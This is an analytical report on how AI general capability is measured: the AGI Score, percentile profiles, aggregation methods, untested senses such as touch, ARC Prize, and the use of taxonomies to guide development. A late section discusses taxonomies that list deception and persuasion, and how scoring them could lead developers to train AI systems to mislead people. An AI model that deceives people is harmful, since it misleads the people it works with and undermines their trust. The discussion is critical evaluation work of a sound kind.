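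### Estimating the world's scores from a smaller sample

A perfect national sample would still leave out most of humanity. Romero and colleagues object that researchers often call a system "human-level" after comparing it with graduate students, collaborators or online workers. They want scales that refer to the whole world's population, and they use levels instead of percentiles. If a share *p* of the world's people would answer a question correctly, its level is

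*L* = −log*ʙ*(*p*),

where *ʙ* is the base of the logarithm. With a base of 10, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question, one in 100 a level 2 question and one in 1,000 a level 3 question. Percentiles squeeze the most capable people between 99 and 100, while levels keep rising.

Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues used language models to estimate the success rate for everyone in the world. They gave the model each question, a description of the people who had taken the test, and that group's success rate. The model's estimate allowed for differences in age, schooling, language and health.

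To check the method, the researchers gave models the results of one group, such as younger people, and asked them to predict the results of the full sample, which were already known. On the ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, five models were wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. This was better than assuming that the full sample would do as well as the group, which gave an average error of 6.8 points.

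On TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science, the average error was 12 to 16 points. The models' predictions correlated with the true results at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, while the groups' own unadjusted scores correlated at about 0.83. The models apparently ranked the questions by difficulty less accurately than the unadjusted scores did. The check was also easier than the real task, because each full sample included the group whose data the model had been given, while an estimate for the world has to cover billions of people who resemble nobody in the data.

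The project gives a more convincing reason not to treat level 3 in one ability as equal to level 3 in another on existing scales. Romero and colleagues had a language model rate each question's demands on scales that assume a tenfold drop in success with every level. They estimated that the drop was about 32-fold for the volume of material a question involves, 17-fold for attention and fivefold for knowledge, with almost no drop for comprehension. These figures also depend on the models' estimates. The researchers used only text questions, so their scales don't yet show how a system compares with people at seeing, hearing or touching.

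### Reading a percentile profile

Burnell and colleagues use their baseline to build a cognitive profile, which shows the percentage of people in the human sample that a system outscores on each faculty. A system that beats 620 of 1,000 people on perception and 80 on metacognition would get 62% for perception and 8% for metacognition.

A faculty contains many abilities, so the evaluator must first combine several test scores into one. Averaging them is simplest. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a statistical method called item response theory may work better. It estimates a person's or system's ability from which questions they get right and how hard those questions are. Correctly counting 40 people in a crowd would then raise the estimate more than correctly counting three dots.

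Percentiles can mislead on tests that nearly everyone passes. Suppose 990 of 1,000 adults name all 20 objects in a set of photos and the other ten name 19. A system that names all 20 outscores only ten people, which puts it at 1%, even though nobody did better. If the evaluator counts each tie as half a win, the system rises to 50.5%. With one mistake, it would then fall to 0.5%, since it would tie with ten people and beat nobody. A system that couldn't recognise a single object would score almost the same, at 0%. The profile therefore needs raw scores next to the percentiles, especially for basic abilities.

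The profile also sets a high standard, since a system that meets it is more evenly capable than most people. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on one or more of the ten faculties has significant cognitive weaknesses, but nearly everyone is below the median on at least one. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Correlations between tests raise that share, but even if scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, it would be only one person in 11.

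That requirement is defensible for a system that has to replace any of several people with different strengths, but it is too strict as a test of whether a system is as capable as a typical person.

### The AGI Score of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues combine their ten domains into one number, the AGI Score, in which each domain contributes up to ten points.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
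| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Most of the gain was in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, and there was none in storage, retrieval or speed. Points can also be very uneven within a domain. All four of GPT-5's retrieval points came from producing ideas and words fluently, and it got none of the four available for avoiding hallucinations. In hearing, it got full marks for recognising speech and none for rhythm.

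GPT-5's score of 57% is the share of the listed tasks that it has mastered, not the share of people it outperforms. A score of 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered every task. Many college graduates would probably score lower, since sample questions ask for the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing efforts to measure AGI, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with people.

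The total also has no margin of error. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that people who grade the same system by hand may reach different estimates, so a difference of a point or two between systems is weak evidence that one is more capable.

The results are also old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% describes a model released a year earlier. Quoting that figure as the state of AI today would be a mistake, particularly for memory or vision, where a new model or a better harness could change the score quickly.

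In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) took the results to suggest that AI was already about halfway to AGI and that the rest would mostly take ordinary research and engineering. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gives a 50% chance that an AI system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. "Halfway" could mislead, because the scoring doesn't ensure that each point is equally hard to gain. The three domains where GPT-5 made no progress account for 23 of its 43 missing points.

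### How the grouping of abilities changes a total

Giving every domain the same weight favors abilities that are split into more domains. If Hendrycks and colleagues had merged their three education domains or their three memory domains into one, each of the other domains would have counted for more.

| Grouping | GPT-5's total |
|---|---|
| Ten domains, as published | 57.0% |
| Knowledge, literacy and mathematics merged into one | 47.1% |
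| The three memory domains merged into one | 64.6% |

GPT-5's answers are the same in every row, so the total changes by more than 17 points only because of where the boundaries fall. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that the total could mislead, because a system could score 90% overall with zero for long-term storage and be functionally impaired by a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the profile with the score.

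### Should a strong domain make up for a weak one?

The AGI Score is an ordinary average, so a one-point gain in mathematics offsets a one-point loss in memory. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that people's abilities depend on one another and that a complex system often performs only as well as its weakest part. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point with the analogy of an engine, whose weakest components limit its power.

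Other kinds of average penalise weak domains. For a system that scores 90% in one domain and 10% in another, the ordinary average is 50%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, is 30%. The harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals, is 18%. A system with 50% in both domains gets 50% on all three.

Fourati places these averages in one family, called generalised means. For *n* domain scores *s*₁ to *sₙ*, the formula is

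*Mₚ* = ((*s*₁*ᵖ* + … + *sₙᵖ*) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*).

The exponent *p* controls how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the ordinary average at *p* = 1, approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and gives the harmonic mean at *p* = −1.

GPT-5's geometric mean is zero, because multiplying anything by its zero for long-term storage gives zero. The harmonic mean is zero too. Fourati considers such results too harsh and the ordinary average too lenient, so his coherence-based measure averages *Mₚ* over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. (He started from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published figure.)

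Fourati replaces exact zeros in the calculation with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using one thousandth would have produced about 31%, and one billionth about 8%. The constant matters much less to the coherence-based measure, which is 24% with one millionth and would be about 22% with a true zero. So the 24% is reasonably robust, but the 16% depends more on the constant than on GPT-5's performance.

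Fourati also compares his results with difficult reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. These scores are closer to 24% and 7% than to 58% and 27%. But a percentage score on a set of puzzles measures something different from a percentage score across ten cognitive domains, and harder or easier puzzles would have changed how closely the numbers matched.

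A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so it rises sharply when even a low score replaces a zero. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% for storage. Its ordinary average rises from 58% to 61%, while its geometric mean jumps from zero to 55%. Even a storage score of 1% would lift the geometric mean to 39%, which is too large a gain for a system that would still remember almost nothing.

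The rule also becomes stricter when evaluators apply it to narrower abilities. In Fourati's recalculation, GPT-5's score for hearing falls from 60% to almost zero because the model scored zero on rhythm, musical judgement and distinguishing the sounds in words. Under the same rule, a person who understands speech perfectly but can't keep a beat would also score almost zero for hearing.

Weak domains deserve more attention than an ordinary average gives them, but how much more depends on the job. A system without long-term memory could translate a letter very well, but it would be a poor personal assistant. Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence. A profile lets each user decide which weaknesses matter, without requiring everyone to agree on a value of *p*.

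### The effect of leaving out a sense

Any method of combining scores can use only the abilities on the list. GPT-4's zeros for vision and hearing lower its total only because the list includes both senses. If Hendrycks and colleagues had left them out, as they did touch, GPT-4 would have scored 27 out of 80, or 33.8%, and GPT-5 47 out of 80, or 58.8%. The gap between the two models would have shrunk from 30 percentage points to 25, because the comparison would have omitted the 10 points GPT-5 gained in vision and hearing.

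GPT-5 has no published score for touch, so including touch in the same calculation requires an assumption. This report assumes a score of zero because the model has no tactile input. If touch becomes an eleventh domain with the same weight as the others, GPT-5 has 57 points out of 110, and its total falls to 51.8%.

The drop is smaller if touch shares a domain with other senses. GPT-5 scored 40% for vision and 60% for hearing, so a single perception domain would average 50%. The list would then have nine equally weighted domains, and the total would be 57.8%. Adding touch to perception, with the same assumed score of zero, lowers that domain to 33.3% and the total to 55.9%. The same assumption therefore lowers GPT-5's total by 5.2 points when touch is a separate domain and by 1.9 points when it is part of perception.

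A score of zero may also be too low. If an evaluator gave GPT-5 pressure readings from two fabrics as tables of numbers, the model might sometimes use them to identify the rougher one. Without a test, an evaluator can honestly report only a range.

| Where touch goes | Total without touch | Touch assumed at 0% | Touch assumed at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A domain of its own, the eleventh | 57.0% | 51.8% | 60.9% |
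| Part of a single perception domain, one of nine | 57.8% | 55.9% | 59.6% |

Leaving touch out has the same effect on the total as assuming a particular score for it. If touch were added as an eleventh domain, the total would stay at 57% only if GPT-5 scored 57% on it. If touch were added to the perception domain instead, the score that would leave the total unchanged is 50%, the average of vision and hearing. Anyone who reads the published total as a measure of all-round ability is therefore assuming that the model is about as good at touch as at everything else, which is very unlikely for a model with no tactile sensors.

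The omission can also put systems in the wrong order. A robot's control system that scored 55% on the ten domains and 80% on touch would rank below GPT-5 on the published list. If touch were added as an eleventh domain, the control system would score 57.3% and GPT-5 would score 51.8%, assuming GPT-5 scores zero on touch.

A stricter formula doesn't solve this problem. The coherence-based measure leaves out a missing domain just as an average does, and it changes more when the domain is added. With true zeros and Fourati's other figures, adding touch with a score of zero would lower GPT-5's score from 22% to about 18%, a loss of almost a fifth, while the ordinary average would fall by about a tenth. The geometric mean would stay at zero.

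If the weights are public, readers can calculate how much an untested ability could affect a total. Adding touch as an eleventh domain would put GPT-5 somewhere between 51.8% and 60.9%, a range of 9.1 points, but the total doesn't show where in that range it belongs. Readers also can't infer the cause of a lower total from the number alone, because doubling the weight of long-term storage would reduce GPT-5 to 51.8% even with touch left out. An evaluator who publishes "57%, touch not tested" gives readers more useful information than one who replaces the missing result with a zero or doesn't mention it.

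## Using the list to decide what to build

A low score shows which ability is weak, but developers still have to find out why. For example, GPT-5 scores zero on long-term memory storage, but OpenAI can't tell from that score what to change. Burnell and colleagues expect cognitive tests to help explain why models fail and to guide improvements. They deliberately don't prescribe how to build systems, so developers have to work out the steps between a test result and a better system.

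### From a low score to a remedy

Suppose a system for counting passengers on railway platforms gives the exact number in only 52 of 100 test photographs. Its developers can look for the cause by removing one possible difficulty at a time.

| Version of the test | Exact counts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 52 |
| Larger photographs, in case small faces were too blurred | 55 |
| Original photographs, with a request to list the people before giving a total | 54 |
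| A bright dot on every person's head | 91 |

The dots help far more than anything else, so the system can probably count well enough but has trouble picking out people who overlap. The profile showed a weakness in visual counting, but the ability that needs work is closer to object recognition. If the developers had relied on the profile alone, they might have spent months trying to improve the system's counting.

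The same method works for broader abilities. Burnell and colleagues break problem solving into understanding the problem, retrieving relevant knowledge, dividing the problem into sub-goals, planning, and carrying out the plan. A developer can supply one of these, such as a correct plan, and see whether the system then succeeds. Burnell and colleagues also separate producing an output from deciding which output to produce. A robot that squashes a peach may have chosen too strong a grip, which calls for better planning, or it may have chosen correctly and failed to control its fingers, which calls for better motor control.

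Once the developers of the platform system know the cause, they have several options. They could train the model on photographs of overlapping people, which might also help it with overlapping suitcases or bicycles. But they would have to collect and label the photographs and check that the model hadn't become worse at something else. They could add a component that marks each person before the model counts. Or they could connect the system to an existing crowd-counting program, which may be enough for platforms. A general-purpose assistant with the same program would still miscount anything the program wasn't made for.

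Adding components doesn't always help. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the three best open-source entries halfway through that year's contest, in which systems play unfamiliar games. The winning team, Tufa Labs, let a small language model write and run its own code to play. The team reported that better underlying models and letting the model see the board as an image improved its results, while hand-crafted tools made them worse. The third-placed entry included software for proposing several moves and choosing among them, but its best run had it switched off. Every game in the hidden set is new, so a tool that suits one game may well hinder play in another.

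Extra software was much more useful on the earlier ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. ARC Prize reports that the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% with a refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly proposes an answer, checks it and revises it. The cost rose from $0.81 to about $31 per puzzle. Each puzzle comes with solved examples, so the software can test a proposed rule before answering. The platform system has no such check because nobody on the platform knows the right number.

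The second-placed ARC-AGI-3 team built its entry so that it could switch each feature on or off and measure its effect. Any developer who adds a component should be able to do the same, because otherwise a company may pay indefinitely for a part that does nothing.

### Retesting on new items

The developers also need photographs they haven't used during development. Suppose they try 20 versions of the system on the same 100 photographs and keep the best. Even if every version would get 80% right in the long run, and their errors are unrelated, the best one will score about 87% on average through luck. On new photographs it will fall back to about 80%. This false gain grows as the developers try more versions.

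The new items should also differ from the old ones in ways that matter. If all the development photographs came from one station, photographs from the same cameras on another day would be a weak test. The maker of the third-placed ARC-AGI-3 entry found that results on the public games did not reliably predict scores on the hidden ones.

A more accurate count on new photographs doesn't guarantee that the product works. Burnell and colleagues stress that cognitive tests can't replace end-to-end tests of a system in the job it will do. On a real platform, the system has to work despite rain on the lens and people walking in and out of view, and it has to report a dangerous crowd soon enough for staff to act.

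### Gubernaut: repairing a component

*Gubernaut* (Sharma, 2026) documents this kind of repair in unusual detail. The paper describes an agent, also called Gubernaut, whose software wraps around a language model to keep its replies calm when a user is hostile. A small model rates each message for intensity, from 0 to 1, and for valence, from −1 (hostile) to +1 (friendly). A fixed program uses the ratings to update a number called arousal. When arousal is high, the program instructs the main model to respond to the evidence and not to mirror the hostility.

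The first version used intensity alone. In a test where an abusive user apologised, arousal kept rising, because the program treated a heartfelt apology as more pressure. Sharma replaced intensity with

provocation = intensity × max(0, −valence).

For example, an insult with intensity 0.8 and valence −0.5 gives a provocation of 0.4, while an equally intense apology with valence +0.5 gives zero. Sharma then tested the new version on apologies with wording not used in development, and arousal fell after every one.

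After this repair, arousal returned to normal but the main model stayed defensive, so Sharma added an instruction telling it that the tension was over. The program sometimes gave that instruction in the middle of an attack, which required a third repair. A developer who had stopped after the first successful retest would have corrected the arousal value but left the model defensive.

In another test, the evaluation software did not forward the valence ratings, so provocation was always zero and the component that responds to hostility never switched on. The system still passed. Sharma attributes the good results to other features, such as calm default instructions and less random output. A good score after adding a component is weak evidence that the component caused it, unless the developer has confirmed that the component was running.

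In the main experiment, Sharma added the controller to four leading models and had all four judge the replies. The judges rated the controlled replies as calmer in 15 of the 16 pairings of model and judge, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. GPT-5.5, which was already calm, gained very little. All the judges were AI models, and Sharma founded the company that makes Gubernaut. The experiment also didn't test models given only a fixed instruction to stay calm. Sharma plans that comparison next, and it is important because one sentence in a prompt would be a much simpler remedy.

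Sharma maps Gubernaut's contributions onto DeepMind's ten faculties. The paper claims measured evidence for metacognition and executive functions, and partial evidence for social cognition. It credits generation, reasoning and problem solving to the underlying model, and makes no claim about learning. Sharma uses the list because it gives a precise vocabulary for saying where in a system a change acts. Describing a design this way is a good use of a taxonomy, but it doesn't show that the list led to the design. Burnell and colleagues' influence is clearer in the testing, since Sharma cites them for the decision to keep the test messages private.

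The match with the taxonomy is also loose. Sharma calls overreacting to provocation a failure of propensity, and Burnell and colleagues leave propensities out of their taxonomy. Gubernaut monitors and controls a model, but it monitors hostility and repetition, not whether answers are correct. Cacioli's metacognition tests measure how well a model withdraws its mistakes. Gubernaut might not improve that, though a developer who saw "metacognition: measured" could easily assume it would.

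### What builders of cognitive architectures chose

Lists of abilities are much older than today's language models. Researchers have long built cognitive architectures, which are designs for how a whole mind represents and uses information. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) surveyed 84 of them. The field had several lists to work from, including Allen Newell's criteria, which included learning, language and self-awareness, and a later list by Adams and others, which covered perception, memory, attention, social interaction, emotion and more.

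The architectures covered these abilities unevenly. Vision was the sense they included most often, although more than half used simulated visual input instead of a camera. Three included smell and one included taste, which it simulated by measuring how well an object conducted electricity. Touch appeared mainly in architectures with a physical body. About a third supported some form of metacognition, and only seven supported creativity. Skills with numbers were so rare that Kotseruba and Tsotsos left them out of their comparison, though they mention a robot that counted the faces in a room.

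Kotseruba and Tsotsos compared the architectures with Adams's list after researchers had built them, so we can't tell from their counts whether any list influenced the designs. The builders' purposes explain much of the pattern. More than a third of the roughly 900 applications were psychological experiments, mostly on memory, perception, attention and decision-making, which don't normally require a sense of smell. Mobile robots do need to detect collisions, and many had touch-sensitive bumpers to do so.

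In the survey, an architecture with only a bumper counts as having touch. A bumper can detect a collision, but it can't be used to tell silk from sandpaper or judge how firmly to hold a peach. A developer working through a list could install one and mark touch as done, especially if the list names no specific abilities under touch.

The survey also credits each architecture with every ability its users had demonstrated in any publication, though most architectures had never shown all of these abilities in one model. Separate demonstrations can therefore look like one broadly capable system. For hearing, many builders used existing speech-to-text software instead of modelling the sense. This was sensible for a robot that takes spoken orders, but it usually discarded the tone of voice.

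### Agents with brain-like parts

Builders of language-model agents have also looked to human cognition for designs. *Brain-inspired AI Agent* (2024) proposed basing an agent's architecture on the structure of the brain as a route to AGI, and said research had not yet focused on such designs. In 2025 Bang Liu, Xinfeng Li and colleagues published a survey, *Advances and challenges in foundation agents*, whose subtitle lists brain-inspired intelligence first, followed by evolutionary, collaborative and safe systems.

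A foundation agent is a system that uses a large pre-trained model to perceive, reason and act towards a goal. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) lists the parts that developers typically add to the model, which keep track of the current situation, carry out actions and manage memory. These parts resemble several entries in a taxonomy of human abilities, but the resemblance doesn't show that developers based them on one.

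A simpler explanation for an agent's memory component is that engineers needed it to fix a practical problem. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) reports that engineers have converged on memory banks, tool use, harnesses and steps in which an agent reflects on its work. It argues for building on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in complex systems, which also deals with getting reliable behaviour from unreliable parts. An engineer whose agent keeps repeating a failed command will add a record of past attempts, with or without a theory of human memory. A memory component is therefore poor evidence that anyone took the idea from a list.

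A system doesn't need a separate component for each faculty on the list. For example, it could satisfy the memory entries without a separate memory module. Matching each faculty to a component would also be difficult, because an ability such as working memory draws on several faculties. A developer who built one module for each of the ten faculties would have to decide which module should contain working memory, and a wrong decision could make the system worse.

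### Starting from vision

Some researchers would start with one sense and expect other abilities to follow. In the white paper *Visual General Intelligence*, Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues (2026) ask whether vision could lead to AGI. They collect the views of computer-vision researchers, who disagree on many points.

One contributor, Yuki Asano, wants a system that learns continuously from what it sees, without labels, and works out which objects persist and how things move before it learns language. It would then use language to name concepts and communicate goals. Developers usually work in the opposite order, starting with a language model and attaching an image processor to it. Asano's design has separate systems for perception, memory, modelling the surroundings, and connecting to tasks and actions.

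Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind would instead train large models to generate video. He reports that the video model Veo 3 can find edges, separate objects from backgrounds and solve some mazes without being trained for those tasks. Edge detection has its own entry in DeepMind's taxonomy. If one kind of training can produce many abilities at once, developers who work through the taxonomy entry by entry may waste effort. They would still need the entries afterwards to find out which abilities the training had missed.

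Shangzhe Wu and Jiajun Wu are more cautious. A model that produces a convincing video of a falling cup can reproduce how falling cups look, but it may not represent the cup's mass or friction at all. They prefer to make such properties an explicit learning target, though they accept that these might eventually emerge from video training. An evaluator could help settle the question by asking the model what would happen if the cup were twice as heavy or the table were wet, and checking the answers against real experiments.

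Deva Ramanan points out that most demonstrations of legged robots, including backflips, use no vision. The robots rely on proprioception, their sense of body position. Ramanan disagrees with some roboticists' view that vision is the least important sense for their work, because it carries much more information about the world than the other senses, but he also calls touch underexplored. A team that used DeepMind's list to build a walking robot would find 13 visual abilities to work on but no entry for proprioception.

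### What ARC Prize redirected

None of these designs provides strong evidence that a taxonomy changed what someone built. There is better evidence that a single benchmark, ARC-AGI, did. At the end of its 2024 contest, ARC Prize (2024) said it knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had shifted their priorities to work on the benchmark, and had heard from several large companies with internal projects. The contest offered a prize pool of more than $1 million and drew 1,430 teams. The best score on the private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% during the contest.

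The count of startups comes from the organisers, who wanted the contest to redirect research and had an interest in reporting that it did. They didn't name the companies or say how much work each had redirected. Model cards are easier to check, and according to ARC Prize, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all reported ARC-AGI results on theirs by the end of 2025. This shows that the largest developers cared about the score, but not that they changed their research to improve it.

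ARC Prize also claims part of the credit for a wider move away from simply making language models larger, and cites OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering. But OpenAI had many reasons to build such a model, including better performance in mathematics and programming. The startups are stronger evidence of the benchmark's influence, because the organisers say those companies changed their plans to work on it.

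ARC-AGI gave developers puzzles to test their systems on, a public ranking and prize money. A taxonomy by itself provides none of these. Developers can't use DeepMind's list to compete on perception, for example, because the list has no agreed tests or published ranking. The AGI Score comes closer because it produces a single number, but its published results are too old to give developers a current ranking.

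A taxonomy could still influence builders indirectly. DeepMind used its framework to choose which faculties needed tests, then paid people to write them. If developers start competing on those tests, both the faculties included in the contest and those left out will affect what they build. ARC Prize's experience suggests this is possible, but its puzzles focus on abstract reasoning. Developers might not give the same attention to ten faculties at once, or to one with no obvious customers.

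### Memory: a listed gap or a paying customer?

Of the gaps on the list, memory seems the most likely to be one that developers are trying to close. Researchers have worked on many kinds of memory for agents since GPT-5 scored zero for storage. Burnell and colleagues also say that current systems often learn only during training or within a single context, and that robust systems should keep learning and retain what they learn.

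Researchers who work on memory tend to give practical reasons for doing so. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* presents memory as a way to turn today's assistants into agents that can handle more complex tasks and behave more predictably. Asano wants continual learning because deployed visual systems stay essentially fixed while the world changes. Teams in the ARC-AGI-3 contest needed memory to finish a game. Tufa Labs' system deleted its oldest messages so that it could keep playing without running out of space, and the second-placed entry updated a set of notes about every ten steps.

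Commercial demand explains the work on long-term memory at least as well as the taxonomies do. A customer who has to explain the same project to an assistant every morning has a good reason to switch to one that remembers it. ARC Prize similarly argues that the pace of automation depends on how much people will invest in the specialist knowledge and automatic checks that AI systems need. Long-term memory was also an obvious weakness before anyone scored it at zero.

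We could separate the explanations by comparing how quickly developers close two gaps that count equally in the total but differ in commercial value. GPT-5 also scored zero for rhythm, which few customers are likely to complain about. If developers closed that gap as quickly as an equally weighted one that loses them sales, the list would be the better explanation. Both influences can also operate together. For example, a product manager who already wants better memory might cite a published zero to help win the budget for it.

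### Improving the score without the ability

A higher score is harder to interpret once developers treat a test as a target. ARC Prize found a warning sign when it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC's puzzles are grids of coloured squares, but the model receives them as numbers. The instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. It had evidently learned ARC's colour code from its training data.

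ARC Prize keeps its official test puzzles private, but its organisers worry that they resemble the public ones so closely that a model could benefit from training on the public set without having seen the private answers. They couldn't tell whether this had happened deliberately or how much it had helped. An evaluator could investigate by presenting the same kind of problem in an unfamiliar format, such as letters in a list instead of numbers in a grid. A large drop in score would suggest that the original score depended partly on familiarity with the format.

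A developer can also succeed on a test by finding a method that works only on that test. When ARC Prize looked back at a 2020 contest, it found that the teams had, between them, solved 49% of the private puzzles, and that all of them had used a form of brute-force search, which tries many possible rules until one fits the examples. A program like this may solve a grid puzzle without being able to do anything else that people would call reasoning.

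CompressARC, a prize-winning entry from 2025, has only 76,000 adjustable values, while large language models have billions. It starts with no training, learns from one puzzle at a time, and solves about 20% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. This is impressive by Chollet's definition, because the system learns a great deal from very little data. But it would be no use to a company that needed a system to reason about contracts. Its score shows how efficiently a program can learn grid puzzles, and a buyer should not treat it as a general reasoning score.

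Private test items protect against memorised answers but not against these problems. A developer who has improved a system's score on one test of an ability should therefore try a second test of the same ability with a different design. If the platform system gained 30 points on the company's photographs but only 2 on another group's crowd scenes, most of the improvement would be specific to the company's test.

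### When the list includes harmful abilities

Developers can do harm by improving an ability as well as by failing to improve it. DeepMind's taxonomy defines deception as misleading others by hiding or disguising one's intentions or actions to achieve goals, and persuasion as influencing other people's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour. Burnell and colleagues warn that both could be harmful. But they also say a generally intelligent system should be expected to show the abilities in their taxonomy, which a developer could read as an instruction to build them.

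The scoring could encourage this. Suppose an evaluator gives equal weight to six social abilities: social perception, theory of mind, cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion. A typical adult scores 50 on each. A system that scores 50 on five of them and zero on deception averages 41.7, so it appears to be socially weaker than a typical adult. Its developers could bring it up to 50 by training it to deceive people. (Burnell and colleagues don't prescribe these weights, but any average that includes deception creates the same incentive.)

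The system may even have scored zero because it refused to take part. A refusal is evidence of what a system tends to do, and an evaluator who records it as a lack of ability confuses the two. The developers might then remove a useful safeguard to improve the profile.

Leaving deception off the list would remove the incentive to build it, but also the reminder to test for it. A system that can plan several steps ahead and work out what people believe may be able to mislead them without being trained to. A company needs to know whether its system can do this before letting it negotiate with customers. Persuasion is harder to classify, because the same skill could help a nurse convince a patient to finish a course of antibiotics or help a fraudster convince someone to hand over their savings.

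Developers would do better to keep such abilities on the list and mark how each entry should be used. They could label visual counting as a target for the platform system, smell as irrelevant to it, and deception as something to measure but never to train for. Evaluators would report the deception score separately and leave it out of any total. If that score rose between two versions, the company would have a reason to investigate before releasing the new one.

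## Finding what an unspecified sense leaves untested

Developers can mark an item as a target, as irrelevant or as something only to measure, but only if it is on the list. To find what the list is missing, they have to start from something else, most usefully the work the system will do.

### An audit that starts from the job

For each task, an evaluator writes down what the system has to find out, which sense would normally supply that information, whether the taxonomy lists an ability for it, and whether the evaluation suite tests that ability. The result is similar to a coverage matrix, but its rows come from the task rather than the taxonomy. If the taxonomy omits something the task needs, the last two columns of that row are blank.

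Burnell and colleagues suggest cooking as one use for the senses they leave unspecified. The table below compares five tasks of a kitchen robot with DeepMind's taxonomy. The robot has cameras, a microphone and mechanical hands. The evaluation suite is hypothetical and tests every ability in the taxonomy.

| Task | What the robot must find out | Sense | Entry in the taxonomy | Test in the suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
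| Take six eggs from a box | How many it has taken | Sight | Visual counting | Yes |
| Turn off the hob when the timer rings | Which sound is the timer | Hearing | Sound recognition | Yes |
| Hand someone a pan | Whether it is hot enough to burn them | Temperature | Sense named, no abilities | No |
| Add milk to a sauce | Whether the milk has gone off | Smell | Sense named, no abilities | No |
| Carry a wet glass | Whether it has started to slip | Touch | Sense named, no abilities | No |

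This robot could score above the human median on all ten faculties. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system with that profile is likely to perform well in many real-world contexts, and the robot may read recipes and count eggs better than most cooks. But it could still hand a child a scalding pan, pour sour milk into the sauce or drop a glass.

The human baseline wouldn't expose the problem, because neither a person nor the robot can feel heat from a photograph of a pan. The person would have a large advantage in a real kitchen, but not in a test that uses photographs.

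The evaluator should also check whether another sense could supply the same information. The robot can infer that a pan is hot if it remembers switching on the hob, but not if somebody else took the pan out of the oven and left it on the counter. For the milk, the robot could read the date on the carton. If 30 of every 1,000 cartons have gone off and only 20 of those are past their date, it will still pour the other 10, which may have been left out on a warm afternoon. A perfect score on a reading test would not reveal this failure. A camera might show the glass slipping, but only if the robot's fingers don't block the view and the robot can tighten its grip in time.

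A missing sense can also be mistaken for a different weakness. DeepMind's taxonomy lists motor control, so an evaluator might include a wet glass in a test of movement and mark the robot down for dropping it. If the robot dropped the glass because it couldn't feel it slipping, the developers could then try to improve finger movements that didn't cause the failure.

The audit's quality depends on its list of tasks, and someone writing that list at a desk will probably describe an ordinary day and leave out problems such as spoiled milk, which a cook can detect by smell. Evaluators can make a better list by watching cooks at work, reading accident records, and asking what could go wrong at each step. They could also ask a cook to prepare a meal in thick gloves or with a nose clip, then note which tasks become slower or less safe. This would reveal uses of touch and smell that the cook had never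 thought to mention.

### Overstated generality: what the composite indices cover

People who want a single number for a model's overall ability often look at a composite index, which combines results from many benchmarks. One of the best known is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index as a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general.

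Artificial Analysis calls its index "primarily text-based", but models that accept images receive them in some of the evaluations. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions worth 10% of the index, includes image questions. GDP.pdf, worth 5%, consists of questions about long professional documents. Every model gets the extracted text, and models with vision also get pictures of the pages. AA-Briefcase, a set of office projects worth 15%, gives models with vision a tool for viewing images. These three evaluations account for 30% of the index, though much less than 30% of a model's score depends on vision. The company measures speech and visual reasoning separately, and the index does not cover touch, smell or temperature.

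Artificial Analysis has started to test physical tasks. In November 2026 it released a preview of AA-Robotics-Sim, in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. A model practises each task five times, keeps only the notes and code it has written, and then faces new scenes with different rooms and lighting. A month earlier the company had previewed a test with physical robot arms. Neither test is among the nine evaluations in the index. Both are much closer to kitchen work than those nine are. But a simulated robot can feel a glass slip only if the software calculates the forces on its fingers and passes them to the model, so an auditor would have to check that the software does both.

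The research organisation Epoch AI makes a broader claim for its Epoch Capabilities Index, describing it as a single "general capability" scale. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks behind the index but does not classify them by modality. Some involve images, including OSWorld, where models operate a computer desktop. PIQA covers everyday physical situations, but its questions are written. None of the 59 names suggests a test of hearing, touch, smell or temperature.

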